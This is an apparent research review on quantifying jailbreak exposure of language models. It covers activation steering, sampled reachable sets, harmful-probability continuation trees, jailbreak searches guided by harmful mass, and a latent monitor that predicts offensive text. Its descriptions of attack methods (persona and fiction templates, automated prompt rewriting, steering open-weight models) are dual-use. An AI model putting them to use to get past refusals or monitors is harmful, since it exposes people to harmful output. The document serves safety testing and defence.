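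There is less evidence on steering and jailbreaks. The figures of 64 and 60 come from changing parameters, not activations. Che and colleagues tested jailbreaks on only nine models, all derived from Llama 3 8B. They found no clear correlation between tampering and their own text attacks, although tampering did correlate with a commercial multi-turn attack.

Mishra and colleagues describe their result as compatible with this work, and it largely is. Internal tests can reveal more failures than text tests, even if a particular failure has no counterpart in text. But Mishra and colleagues also write that failure under steering "is not evidence of end-user risk unless adversaries can modify activations", which goes too far. If models that fail under tampering also tend to fail under text attacks, failure under tampering is some evidence of failure under text attacks, and a theorem about exact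 matches does not change that. It is unclear how strong this evidence is for jailbreaks.

Text tests have the advantage that their results accurately reflect how a system behaves in practice, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. A text attack on a complete chatbot has to get past the filters as well as the model, while a steering test on the model alone doesn't test the filters.

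### Open-weight models and text-only services

A successful steering attack on an open-weight model is a lower bound on exposure, because anyone who downloads the model can repeat the attack. The developer can't rely on a system prompt to prevent this, since the attacker can delete the prompt, as the results for Llama 2 70B illustrate. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that tampering is becoming easier and that the best open-weight models are only several months behind closed ones.

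When users can reach a model only through text, the company may steer it, for example as a defence, but users cannot. The company can still use a steering attack in its own tests to find out whether the model has dangerous knowledge that it normally refuses to share. If the steered model writes a correct synthesis route that nobody gave it, safety training has hidden the knowledge without removing it. An attacker using text would need the model to have that knowledge, but would also need a prompt that gets past the refusals and any filters, which the steering test doesn't provide.

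Steering the Llama 3 model that had latent adversarial training had a measured success rate of 91%. Apart from errors in judging the replies, this is a lower bound on the success rate for an attacker who can steer the model. The same experiment gives a lower bound of only zero for an attacker limited to text, and no upper bound for either attacker.

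## Estimating reachable sets from random samples

A tester who can't see inside a model can still send it many prompts and record the replies. Cheng and colleagues' GenCtrl toolkit, released in January 2026, uses those replies to estimate the reachable set with a statistical guarantee. The guarantee covers only prompts drawn at random, which is not how attackers choose theirs.

### From conversations to bins

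In GenCtrl, each turn of a conversation is one time step. The conversation begins with a starting text x₀. At each turn, the user supplies an input u and the model writes a reply x. A fixed function h, called the readout map, turns the reply into a measured value y = h(x), such as its length in characters, a formality score from 0 to 1, or a toxic or non-toxic label.

The reachable set after t turns contains every value that some sequence of t inputs can produce from x₀. Nobody can try every sequence, so the toolkit samples some of them. The tester chooses a probability distribution over inputs and divides the possible values into N bins. If the readout gives categories, such as toxic and non-toxic, each category is a bin. If it gives a formality score from 0 to 1 and the tester accepts an error of 0.1, the tester splits that range into ten bins.

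A program then runs a new conversation with randomly drawn inputs and measures the last reply. It does this m times. The estimated reachable set is the set of all observed values, widened by the accepted error if the readout is a continuous score. For example, if five conversations end in replies of 3, 5, 5, 8 and 3 characters, the estimate is {3, 5, 8}.

The program also saves the inputs, so for each observed category the tester has a prompt that produced it. Each observation is a lower bound on exposure, just like a successful red-teaming attempt. The theorem is needed for the bins that received no replies.

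### How many samples are enough

Suppose a random input has a probability of at least p of producing a reply in a certain bin. The chance that all m samples miss that bin is at most (1 − p)^m. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing one or more of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. This is no greater than a chosen δ if

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p).

This is the main part of Cheng and colleagues' Theorem 1, which also requires m to be at least N. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate then includes every bin whose probability is p or more. The proof assumes only that the samples are independent and the number of bins is finite, and nothing about the model.

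The number of bins has little effect on how many samples are needed. With p and δ both at 0.05, two bins need 72 samples and 100 bins need 149. The threshold p matters much more, because halving it roughly doubles the number of samples.

Cheng and colleagues tested the theorem on Gemma3-4B, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters. They used 10,000 replies to approximate the true distribution and ran the procedure 200 times at each sample size. The formula required 104 samples, but about 40 were enough in practice.

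### Safe and unsafe replies

When a fine division would need too many samples, Cheng and colleagues recommend using few bins, for instance one for safe replies and one for unsafe replies. With N = 2, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.001, the formula gives

m ≥ log(0.025) / log(0.999) ≈ 3,687.03,

so 3,688 samples are enough. If none of them is unsafe, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs from that distribution produce an unsafe reply. A tester interested only in the unsafe bin needs just 2,995 samples, which is the ordinary confidence limit for a red-teaming run with no successes.

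Cheng and colleagues say that a target missing from the estimate is "unreachable" with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem doesn't support this, because it doesn't cover bins with a probability below p. If 1 in 10,000 inputs produced an unsafe reply, a tester who drew 3,688 samples would see no unsafe reply 69% of the time. The tester would then declare unsafe replies unreachable, even though a service that received a million inputs from the same distribution would produce about 100 of them a day.

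The paper's toxicity example uses eight bins with the same p and δ and gives a sample size of 2,204, but the formula gives 5,073. The example appears to use a base-10 logarithm for the numerator. With 2,204 samples, the theorem guarantees a confidence of only about 12%, not 95%, so anyone planning a safety test should use the formula instead of the example's figure.

Any errors by the judge also affect the result. If an automatic judge misses 10% of the harmful replies these inputs produce, an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of replies judged harmful becomes a limit of about 1 in 900 on the rate of harmful replies. The error is worse if the judge consistently misses one type of harmful reply, such as instructions in code, because no number of samples would reveal those replies.

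### Reaching a value from every starting text

Theorem 1 covers a single starting text, but a designer may want, for example, a chatbot that can write formally however the conversation began. The toolkit therefore samples k starting texts, estimates a reachable set for each, and keeps only the values that appear in all k estimates (their intersection).

Cheng and colleagues define the α-controllable set because requiring success from every starting text would be too strict. A bin belongs to the set if, for at least a share 1 − α of starting texts, a random input produces an output in the bin with probability at least p. With α = 0.1, this must hold for at least 90% of starting texts.

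If the individual estimates are accurate, a bin that falls short of this standard survives the intersection with probability less than (1 − α)^k. Theorem 2 uses this fact to limit the bins that the toolkit wrongly keeps. Let ε be the total error the tester accepts, δ_C the accepted chance of failure from sampling too few starting texts, and δ_R the accepted chance of failure for each reachable set. If

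k ≥ log(ε·δ_C) / log(1 − α),

then the error stays below ε with probability at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k. In the formality experiments, the toolkit chose 61 starting texts and 204 samples for each, or 12,444 conversations per model. A bin that fewer than 90% of starting texts reach would survive 61 intersections less than 0.2% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that the procedure never drops a bin that belongs in the α-controllable set. Suppose 95% of starting texts reach a bin and the other 5% never do. The bin belongs in the set, but it would remain after 61 intersections only about 4% of the time. A bin can therefore be missing from the estimate even when most starting texts reach it.

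### Formality, word length and images

For the formality test, another language model wrote ordinary conversation openings as the starting texts. The user's first input asked for a story with a randomly chosen level of formality, and a classifier scored the reply. If the score didn't match the request, the next input used a fixed template to give the model its score and ask it to try again, for up to five turns. In one version, the first input also included five example texts with their formality levels.

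When asked for text with a formality of 25.65%, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B wrote about being tired of the weather and scored 12.27%. After feedback, it wrote about being fed up with the rain and scored 25.24%. Feedback didn't always help, and when asked for 96.31%, the model scored above 99.6% four times in a row.

Without examples, none of the three models tested could cover the whole range of formality within five turns. The table shows how much of the range was in the estimated controllable set when the prompt included examples. It also shows results for a task in which the user asked for a sentence with a certain average word length.

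| Model | Formality | Average word length |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 57% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 7% |
| Gemma3-4B | 100% | 61% |

Qwen's results show that control over one property is weak evidence of control over another. On the word-length task, Qwen often produced stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". A test of formality or word length therefore cannot replace a test of harmful output.

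The intersection can also make a model look less capable than it is, because a value is excluded from the estimate if it is missing for even one of the sampled starting texts. For example, SmolLM3-3B usually complied when asked for an even or odd number, but it failed the controllability test.

Larger models were more controllable. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable set covered more of the formality range as size increased, but precision improved less. The 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for a model that picked its formality at random. String length and average word length also became easier to control as models grew.

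Cheng and colleagues asked four image generators for between 0 and 20 objects of a given kind on a white background. The best, FLUX-s, was typically off by about 3.5 objects. In a test of colour saturation, FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, reached the full range of values, but the results had almost no correlation with the requests, so a user could not reliably get a particular value.

None of these tasks required a model to do anything it was trained to refuse, so the finding that larger models are easier to control doesn't show that they are easier to jailbreak. Better control could make a model more likely to follow both an attacker's instructions and a system prompt that forbids harmful replies.

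### What "not controllable" means

The inputs in these experiments varied very little. In the formality test without examples, the template fixed everything in the input except one random number. If a value is outside the estimated set, then for at least one starting text, this template rarely or never produced it. Someone free to write any prompt might produce it easily.

In their later review, Amo Alonso and Pavone report that when the prompt includes no examples, the controllable set for Gemma3-4B covers barely half the range of formality after five turns. They call most of the rest "provably-not-reachable". But the same model covered the whole range when the prompt included five examples, so prompts can reach those values.

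A certificate of this kind holds only for the distribution of prompts that the tester used. Amo Alonso and Pavone also write that it holds "independent of any particular prompt distribution", but Cheng and colleagues, who include Amo Alonso, correctly warn that guarantees do not transfer to a new distribution of inputs. The confusion may come from the term "distribution-free", which means that a tester can apply the theorem to any distribution.

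### Intersection for designers, union for defenders

A defender needs the union of the reachable sets over starting texts, because it shows whether a chatbot can do something harmful from at least one starting text. The intersection shows what the chatbot can do however the conversation begins, which is what a designer needs to know.

Suppose a company runs three chatbots with different system prompts, and users can get unsafe replies from only one of them. Those replies are in the union of the three reachable sets but not in their intersection, so measuring only the intersection would miss the company's exposure. Even the looser α-controllable set, with α = 0.1, would exclude unsafe replies that users could get under 89% of system prompts.

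Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that a single adversarial starting text can empty the strict intersection. This makes the measure too fragile for a designer. It is also misleading for a defender, because adding one heavily guarded chatbot to the sample could remove unsafe replies from the intersection without making any of the other chatbots safer.

If a chatbot has one fixed system prompt, the defender needs only Theorem 1. If it has many, a tester can draw a system prompt and an input together for each sample and pool the results. Devonport and Arcak (2019), whose method inspired Cheng and colleagues' toolkit, sample this way. Theorem 1 applies to the pooled samples, so after 3,688 safe replies the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 pairs of system prompt and input are unsafe.

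That limit is an average over all the chatbots, so it can hide a badly protected one. If 1 in 2,000 system prompts offered no protection at all and the rest were perfect, the pooled test would still find nothing 16% of the time, even if every input was a harmful request.

### Outputs that users fail to reach

The simulated user in the formality test followed a fixed script. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), real people tried to steer models towards a goal. In the title, "reachable" describes outputs that users manage to get. The reachable set of control theory is closer to what the paper calls the producible set, which contains everything a model can generate.

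Vafa and colleagues divide a user's disappointment into two parts. Let r_best be the value to the user of the best possible output, r_model the value of the best output the model can produce, and r_user the value of what the user gets. Then

r_best − r_user = (r_best − r_model) + (r_model − r_user).

The first bracket measures the model's limits, and the second measures the failure to steer it. In the experiment to isolate the second, each model generated an image, and people had five attempts to reproduce it with the same model. The model had just produced the image, so the goal was certainly producible.

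Across ten image models and 554 goal images, other people rated the attempts unsatisfactory 60% of the time. Practice helped only a little. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Vafa and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each user's first prompt without seeing the goal or any results. These blind rewrites produced 52% of the improvement that people achieved with the same number of attempts, and 87% with 20 rewrites.

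A smaller study asked participants to get five language models to reproduce 118 rewritten news headlines. Participants could not use words from the rewritten headline unless they also appeared in the original, which prevented them from asking the model to repeat the rewritten version. Raters were very satisfied with only 17% of the results.

These numbers show that ordinary users often fail to get outputs that a model can produce. That isn't evidence of protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker doesn't need one specific text, as the headline test required, and can make far more than five attempts. The success of blind rewriting suggests that undirected attempts can account for much of an attacker's success, and a program can make thousands of them cheaply.

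When Vafa and colleagues let people choose between suggested variations of an image instead of rewriting the prompt, the average improvement more than doubled. The same model generated the images in both cases, so the low scores for text prompts were partly due to the steering method rather than to limits on what the model could produce.

### Attackers choose their prompts

Suppose exactly one five-token string jailbreaks a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000^5, or about 3 × 10^23, possible five-token strings. A tester drawing a million at random per second would need about ten billion years on average to find the one that works, so a sample of realistic size would almost certainly not include it. The resulting guarantee that fewer than 1 in 1,000 random strings work would be true, but the model would still be exposed.

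An attacker can do much better than chance with a search program like the one Bhargava and colleagues used, because each step helps guide the next. Once someone finds a working string, others can copy it, so its probability under the tester's distribution no longer matters.

The same problem arises with ordinary language. If a model always answers one request in a test set of 5,000 harmful requests, 3,688 random draws with replacement will miss that request 48% of the time, but an attacker who learns of it will use it every time.

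A tester can make the sample more relevant by drawing from a distribution of attacks, such as the prompts produced by a language model trained to write jailbreaks. The guarantee then covers that attacker but not a better one. Li and colleagues' prompt-writing model, for example, improved so much with further training that samples from its early version would have been a poor guide to the later one.

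Theorem 1 also requires independent samples. It can cover an attacker who adapts within a conversation, because the whole conversation counts as one sample, but not a red-teaming program that applies lessons from one conversation to the next, as many of the most effective ones do.

Cheng and colleagues list reachable sets "under adversarial inputs" among the possible future uses of their toolkit. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test. A useful test would fix the system prompt, draw from a stated mix of attacks and have a judge label each reply safe or unsafe. Any unsafe reply would give a lower bound on exposure. If every reply were safe, the test would put an upper bound on the success rate of that mix of attacks, but not on what a deliberately chosen prompt could do.

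Two papers from October 2026 apply reachability to jailbreaks by other methods. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) calculates the range of scores that a simple text classifier can give when an attacker changes its input token vectors by a limited amount. This gives a proven upper bound on the classifier's scores, but not on what a language model can write, and the proof doesn't extend to the more complex jailbreak detector that Thapliyal also tests. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses jailbreak prompts on language models, but examines the possible continuations of each prompt instead of estimating a reachable set from random inputs.

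## Measuring how much probability lies on harmful continuations

A chatbot that samples its replies can refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. Testers who use greedy decoding see only one reply to each request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply, but when they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% produced at least one.

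In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues try to calculate the probability of a harmful reply to a single prompt without having to sample replies until one appears. Their method, bounded continuation analysis, arranges the most likely replies in a tree, has a judge label them, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

### Harmful reachability

The probability that a model continues a prompt x with a particular text y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Kapoor and colleagues define the harmful reachability of x as

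H(x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over every continuation y of L tokens that the judge labels harmful.

If a request has a harmful reachability of 0.2, a user who sends it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. At 0.002, the chance is 2%. Greedy decoding could produce the same refusal in both cases.

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, ask instead whether any single harmful reply has a probability above a chosen threshold. The total probability of harmful replies can be high even when no single one is likely. For example, a million harmful replies with a probability of one in ten million each add up to 10%.

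Nobody can compute the full sum, because the judge would have to label every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 7 × 10^40 continuations of only eight tokens.

### Pruning the tree

The continuations form a tree with the prompt at its root, and each branch adds one token. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) introduced a rule for pruning such trees as part of a tool called LLMChecker, and Kapoor and colleagues adopted the rule. At each node, the program keeps the most likely next tokens, in order, until their combined probability reaches α or k tokens have been kept.

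Suppose α is 0.9 and k is 3. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.92, the program keeps only that one. If the four most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, it keeps the first three and discards the rest, which have a combined probability of 25%. It assigns that 25% to a separate end state without rescaling the three it keeps, so the probabilities in the tree are still the model's own.

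Gross and colleagues found some evidence that considering only the most likely tokens at each step misses little of the probability. Across 153 ordinary prompts, the three most likely tokens held more than 90% of the probability on average in Google's Gemma models, though Llama 2 spread its probability more widely. In one small test on Gemma 2B, they calculated the chance of male-leaning wording within two tokens as 0.005 when they allowed up to 32,000 tokens per step and 0.004 when they allowed nine.

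The experiments measured gender bias, copied text, sentiment and readability after short openings such as "The player won because". They did not test jailbreaks. A probability of zero must also be interpreted carefully. BERT, an older model, had a zero probability of both male-leaning and female-leaning wording, but only because it produced no useful text.

Kapoor and colleagues set α to 0.99, k to 2 and the depth to eight tokens. The tree then has at most 256 leaves, and building it takes at most 255 model evaluations, run in eight batches. Qwen2.5-7B is the judge and labels each leaf. The harmful mass is the total probability of the leaves it labels harmful.

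### A tree with four leaves

In the following example, each short phrase counts as one token, the tree is two tokens deep, and k is 2. Someone asks a model for dangerous instructions. The model's reply begins "I can't" with probability 0.70 and "Sure," with probability 0.20, and the program discards all other openings.

| Continuation | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.630 | Safe |
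| "I can't recommend it, but first" | 0.70 × 0.06 = 0.042 | Harmful |
| "Sure, here are the steps" | 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.150 | Harmful |
| "Sure, let's discuss the risks" | 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.030 | Safe |
| All discarded branches | 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.148 | Unknown |

Greedy decoding gives the reply in the first row, so an ordinary test would record a refusal. The harmful mass is 0.042 + 0.150 = 0.192. If every discarded branch were harmful, the total would be 0.340, so the true harmful reachability lies between 0.192 and 0.340.

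A program can get the same figure by working backwards from the leaves. The chance of reaching a harmful leaf is 0.75 after "Sure," and 0.06 after "I can't", so at the root it is 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.06 = 0.192. This method gives every partial reply a probability of ending in harm, which value functions estimate during generation.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) show in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that the harmful leaves of any partial tree give a valid lower end for the range, whatever pruning rule is used. Their program looks for harmful branches with a difference-of-means vector, like those used for activation steering. If the vector is a poor guide, the bound is weaker but still correct. For one harmful request to Llama 3.2 3B, they proved that the probability of a harmful reply was at least about 4 in 10 million, while ordinary sampling with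 the same number of tokens found no harmful replies.

Some programs report both a lower and an upper bound on the probability of harmful output. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) describe one in *BEAVER*. Their verifier always expands the most likely unfinished reply next and counts all discarded probability towards the upper bound. They tested models of up to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts that pushed the models towards toxic text. On average, the probability of writing something toxic within 32 tokens was between 76% and 98% for Llama 3.3 70B and between 9% and 32% for Qwen3-4B.

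For 142 of those 300 prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues proved that Qwen3-4B had at most a 10% chance of producing toxic text. This upper bound on exposure holds only for those exact prompts, the first 32 tokens of the reply, and toxicity as one classifier defines it. Reducing the average gap between the lower and upper bounds for Qwen3-4B from 0.27 to 0.18 took about 50 times as many evaluations of the model.

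### Four models that all refuse

Kapoor and colleagues measured harmful mass on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers subjects such as malware, fraud and harassment. They then extended the measure to attackers who rewrite their requests. If x₀ is the original request and x₁ to x_q are the other prompts an attacker tries, then

GAS(q) = the largest of H(x₀), H(x₁), …, H(x_q),

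where H is now the harmful mass in the pruned tree. They call this measure generative-attack susceptibility. For the attack, they used 18 templates that wrap a request in, for example, a fictional story or a persona. The attack success rate in the table is the share of requests for which any template ever produced a reply judged harmful.

| Model | Greedy success rate, no attack | Harmful mass, no attack | Attack success rate, 18 templates | Largest harmful mass, 18 templates |
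|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |

Without an attack, the four models look equally safe under greedy decoding, but their harmful mass differs by a factor of about 100. Mistral accounts for nearly all of this difference, since the other three are within 0.002 of one another.

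Mistral puts the most probability on harmful continuations without an attack, but under attack both Qwen models put more on them than Mistral does. Choosing among 18 fixed templates was enough to raise this probability from 0.004 to 0.907 for Qwen2.5-7B. A low score on plain requests is therefore very weak evidence that a model will resist jailbreaks.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that success rates stop being informative under attack, because three models reach 100%. Those rates are partly due to how they counted successes. They sampled 100 replies for each combination of request and template, so each request apparently had 1,800 chances to succeed. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000 would give a success rate of about 84% even if no reply were harmful. The share of those replies that were harmful could well have separated the models too. The results are a good argument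 against relying on one greedy reply, or on whether any of 1,800 replies was harmful, but not against success rates in general.

The success rates under attack also seem to come from fewer requests than the rest of the table. A rate of 76.7% isn't possible with 100 requests, but it matches 23 out of 30, and Kapoor and colleagues used a subset of 30 when they sampled replies.

### The unreported upper end

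Kapoor and colleagues count the discarded probability as "unknown" but publish only the probability on harmful continuations. Their scores are therefore lower bounds, and they don't report the upper bounds.

If two tokens were always enough to reach the 99% threshold, the tree would keep at least 0.99^8, or about 92%, of the probability. When two tokens aren't enough, it may keep much less. For example, if the two most likely tokens held 90% of the probability at every step, the tree would keep only 0.9^8, or about 43%.

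There is some evidence that two tokens often cover too little of the probability. When Lin and colleagues restricted Llama 3.1 8B to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, their search had about 2.3 tokens to choose from at each step, even at a low temperature of 0.6. But that search is designed to follow unlikely branches, where the next token may be harder to predict. Refusals are much more uniform. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of 91 greedy refusals by a Qwen2.5 model began with the words "I'm sorry, but I". The tree may therefore keep most of the probability when a model refuses firmly.

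The missing upper bounds matter much more for low scores than for high ones. Probabilities add up to 1, so a harmful mass of 0.907 leaves at most 0.093 unknown, whereas the true value behind Llama's 0.002 could in principle be almost anything above that. Most of the discarded branches are probably harmless, but if 5% of the replies were both discarded and harmful, the true figure would be 26 times the published one. Publishing the unknown mass would supply the upper bounds, and the program would only need to add up the probability it discards.

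### Comparing the scores with sampled replies

To test whether harmful mass predicts what a model will do, Kapoor and colleagues combined 30 of the requests with each of the 18 templates, for 540 prompts per model. They sampled 100 replies to each prompt and had a different judge, a classifier based on Mistral 7B, label them. They then ranked the prompts by harmful mass and by the share of replies judged harmful, and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

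| Model | Rank correlation | Success rate of the top-scoring template compared with a random one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.72 | 4.9 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.73 | 7.4 times |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 2.6 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 6.7 times |

Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and some templates work better on all requests. These differences could produce a correlation even if harmful mass carried no information about particular combinations of request and template. Kapoor and colleagues ran a regression that accounts for both effects, and the relationship remained positive.

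The correlations support using harmful mass to decide which prompts to test first. They give weaker support for treating a score as a probability, because scores that were always half the true rate would still rank the prompts perfectly. The comparison also covers only prompts with a template, so it doesn't directly check the scores for plain requests, including the 0.211 that sets Mistral apart.

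### Searching for jailbreaks with the score

Automated attacks often have one language model repeatedly rewrite a request while a judge scores the results. Kapoor and colleagues took one such method, which drafts several rewrites per round and keeps the most promising, and replaced the judge's score with harmful mass. They ran each version 120 times per model. For these tests they dropped the smallest Qwen model and added a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering.

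The table shows how often a search found at least one working prompt, and how often the attack succeeded when harmful mass was also used to select the single final prompt.

| Model | Judge guides the search | Harmful mass guides the search | Harmful mass guides the search and picks the final prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0% | 58.3% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 64.2% | 73.3% | 31.7% |
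| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% | 38.3% | 17.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.8% | 62.5% | 36.7% |

Harmful mass guides a search for jailbreak prompts about as well as a judge does, but it is bad at identifying which prompt works. On DeepSeek's model, the search found a working prompt in 73.3% of runs, but the prompt with the highest harmful mass worked in only 31.7%. This is probably because a reply can begin in a compliant tone and then give nothing useful, or answer a rewritten request that has drifted from the original.

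When the judge picks the final prompt, the success rate necessarily returns to the full 73.3%, because the same judge decides what counts as a success. The results were similar with a simpler attack that refines one prompt at a time, except on Mistral, where searches guided by harmful mass did clearly worse than those guided by the judge (43.8% compared with 53.8%).

Kapoor and colleagues emphasise that the two kinds of search find partly different jailbreaks. On DeepSeek's model, at least one of them succeeded in 81.7% of paired runs, a higher rate than either achieved alone. But running any second search gives an attacker another chance. If these two had succeeded independently, at least one would have worked about 90% of the time, so the 81.7% is not evidence that they exploit different weaknesses. A better test would compare this pair with two judge-guided searches.

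### What eight tokens can show

An eight-token tree covers only the beginning of a reply. Lin and colleagues found that refusals by Llama 3.1 8B average about 23 tokens, so the tree ends before a typical refusal does. For the Qwen2.5 model in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, the stock opening would take up most of the eight tokens. The tree can't show whether a model complies after apologising, which Lin and colleagues say is common.

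A judge might also make the opposite error, labelling "Sure, here is how you can" harmful when the model would have gone on to give harmless advice. The proof by Nazeri and colleagues avoids this by assuming that a text that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows. That assumption is reasonable for a list of forbidden phrases but not for a judge's prediction from an unfinished sentence. Harmful mass at a depth of eight is therefore a lower bound on the probability of openings that the judge labels harmful, but it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the probability of harmful finished replies.

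There is still a case for shallow trees. Kapoor and colleagues cite research that traces the weakness of safety training to its concentration on the first few tokens. If those tokens mostly determine whether a model refuses or complies, a tree of openings captures the important step. The rank correlations suggest that shallow trees often capture it.

Deeper trees quickly become impractical because each extra token can double the number of leaves. At 20 tokens there would be about a million. Lin and colleagues search deeper with a program that tries promising branches first. With a limit of ten minutes per prompt, the program ran out of time on 41% to 70% of prompts, depending on the model, and reached no verdict on them.

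The scores also depend on the judge. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their figures hold only for the version of the judge they used. Taking the maximum over many prompts makes the judge's overratings matter more. If the judge had a 5% chance of badly overrating each template, and the errors were independent, at least one of 18 templates would get an inflated score 60% of the time, and the maximum would probably be an inflated score. The attack measure can therefore be too high even for the prompts the attacker tried.

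The harmful mass also depends on sampling settings, which companies often change by lowering the temperature or cutting off unlikely tokens. A value calculated for one setting may be badly wrong for another. Lin and colleagues found sufficiently likely harmful replies to 24% of 128 harmful prompts under Llama 3.1 8B's default settings. When they changed the cut-off so that the model always chose from a fixed number of the most likely tokens, the figure rose above 90%.

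### Larger models and untried prompts

The four models in the main comparison have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and all are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The main obstacle to testing larger models is access to the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, which the method needs at every step. The amount of computation is a smaller problem, since 255 evaluations are about as many as a model needs to write a 255-token reply. Someone running an open-weight model can read the probabilities directly, but outsiders usually could not run the analysis on a closed model. Its developer could do so internally, though the result would describe the model without the filters around it.

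Models that reason before they answer need a different procedure, because eight tokens would cover only the start of the reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues sample complete chains of reasoning and then calculate bounds on the probability of a harmful answer after each one. In two such models, 5.8% and 3.0% of the chains that ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request still left a more than 10% chance of a toxic answer. The bounds for each chain are proven, but the 5.8% and 3.0% rates are estimates from the sampled chains.

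Even a perfect calculation for each tested prompt would leave out untested prompts. GAS(q) cannot fall as the attacker tries more prompts, so it is at best a lower bound for an attacker who can write anything. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.144 after 18 templates, by far the lowest of the four models. Yet on the same model, the prompt-writer that Li and colleagues trained got harmful replies to 98% of their 50 requests. Publishing the unknown mass would put an upper limit on the harmful reachability of each tested template, but not of the prompts Li and colleagues found.

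## Working backward from harmful outputs

A continuation tree starts from a prompt and follows the possible replies forward. Control engineers often work backward from the failures they want to prevent, calculating which earlier states lead to them. For a language model, this calculation could identify a reply or conversation that is heading toward harm before any harmful text appears.

### Unavoidable failure and possible failure

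Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, give the example of two aircraft. The target set contains every state in which they are closer than the five-mile minimum that US regulators allow. The backward reachable set contains every state from which they can be too close at the end of a given period. The backward reachable tube contains every state from which they can be too close at any point during that period. Safety engineers usually need the tube, because it is still a failure if the aircraft come too close and then separate.

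The calculation treats the second aircraft as a worst-case disturbance. The tube consists of the states from which the second aircraft can bring the two too close no matter what the first pilot does, so the first pilot always has a safe manoeuvre from any state outside it.

In a jailbreak, the user is trying to cause the failure. In the heated room example, the heater can add up to 10°C in an hour and the vaccine spoils above 24°C, so a malicious occupant can ruin the vaccine within an hour if the room starts above 14°C. The loss is unavoidable only if the room starts above 24°C, because at lower temperatures the occupant could leave the heater off. An engineer looking for unavoidable failures would therefore count only starting temperatures above 24°C. A defender also has to count those between 14°C and 24°C, because a chatbot is exposed in every state from which some prompt leads to harm.

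In formulas, the two questions differ by one operation. Let ℓ(z) be a score that is positive when state z is safe and zero or negative when it is a failure, and let z′ be the state that follows z under input u. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which studies safety filters based on learned simulators, gives the usual engineering rule for the value V of a state:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over u of V(z′)}.

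A negative value means that the system will fail even under the best possible control. For an attacker who chooses u, the maximum becomes a minimum:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), min over u of V(z′)}.

If a state has a value of zero or less, some sequence of inputs leads from it to failure. An exact solution would show whether each starting state is exposed. But it requires finding the worst next prompt in every state, which is the same search problem that makes k-ε controllability hard to measure.

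The number of state variables is another obstacle. Standard methods calculate the value at every point of a grid, and Bansal and colleagues warn that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with ten points along each of 100 dimensions would have 10^100 points, and a language model's activations have far more than 100 dimensions. Researchers therefore train neural networks to estimate the value, but these estimates lack the guarantee that an exact calculation would give.

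### How BRT-Align predicts offensive text

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, built a system called BRT-Align that estimates a value as a model writes. The state z is the activation of the latest token at the model's 20th layer. They assume greedy decoding, so each reply follows a single path. The score is

ℓ(z) = 0.5 − c,

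where c is the probability that the text so far is offensive, according to a classifier that other researchers had trained on about 58 million tweets. The value of a state is the lowest score from that token to the end of the reply. Suppose a reply has four tokens.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Value | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

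The values are computed backward from the last, which equals the last score, 0.3. The third is the smaller of −0.1 and 0.3, the second is the smaller of 0.2 and −0.1, and the first is the smaller of 0.4 and −0.1. The monitor raises an alarm when the value is zero or less, so it warns at token 1, two steps before the text becomes offensive.

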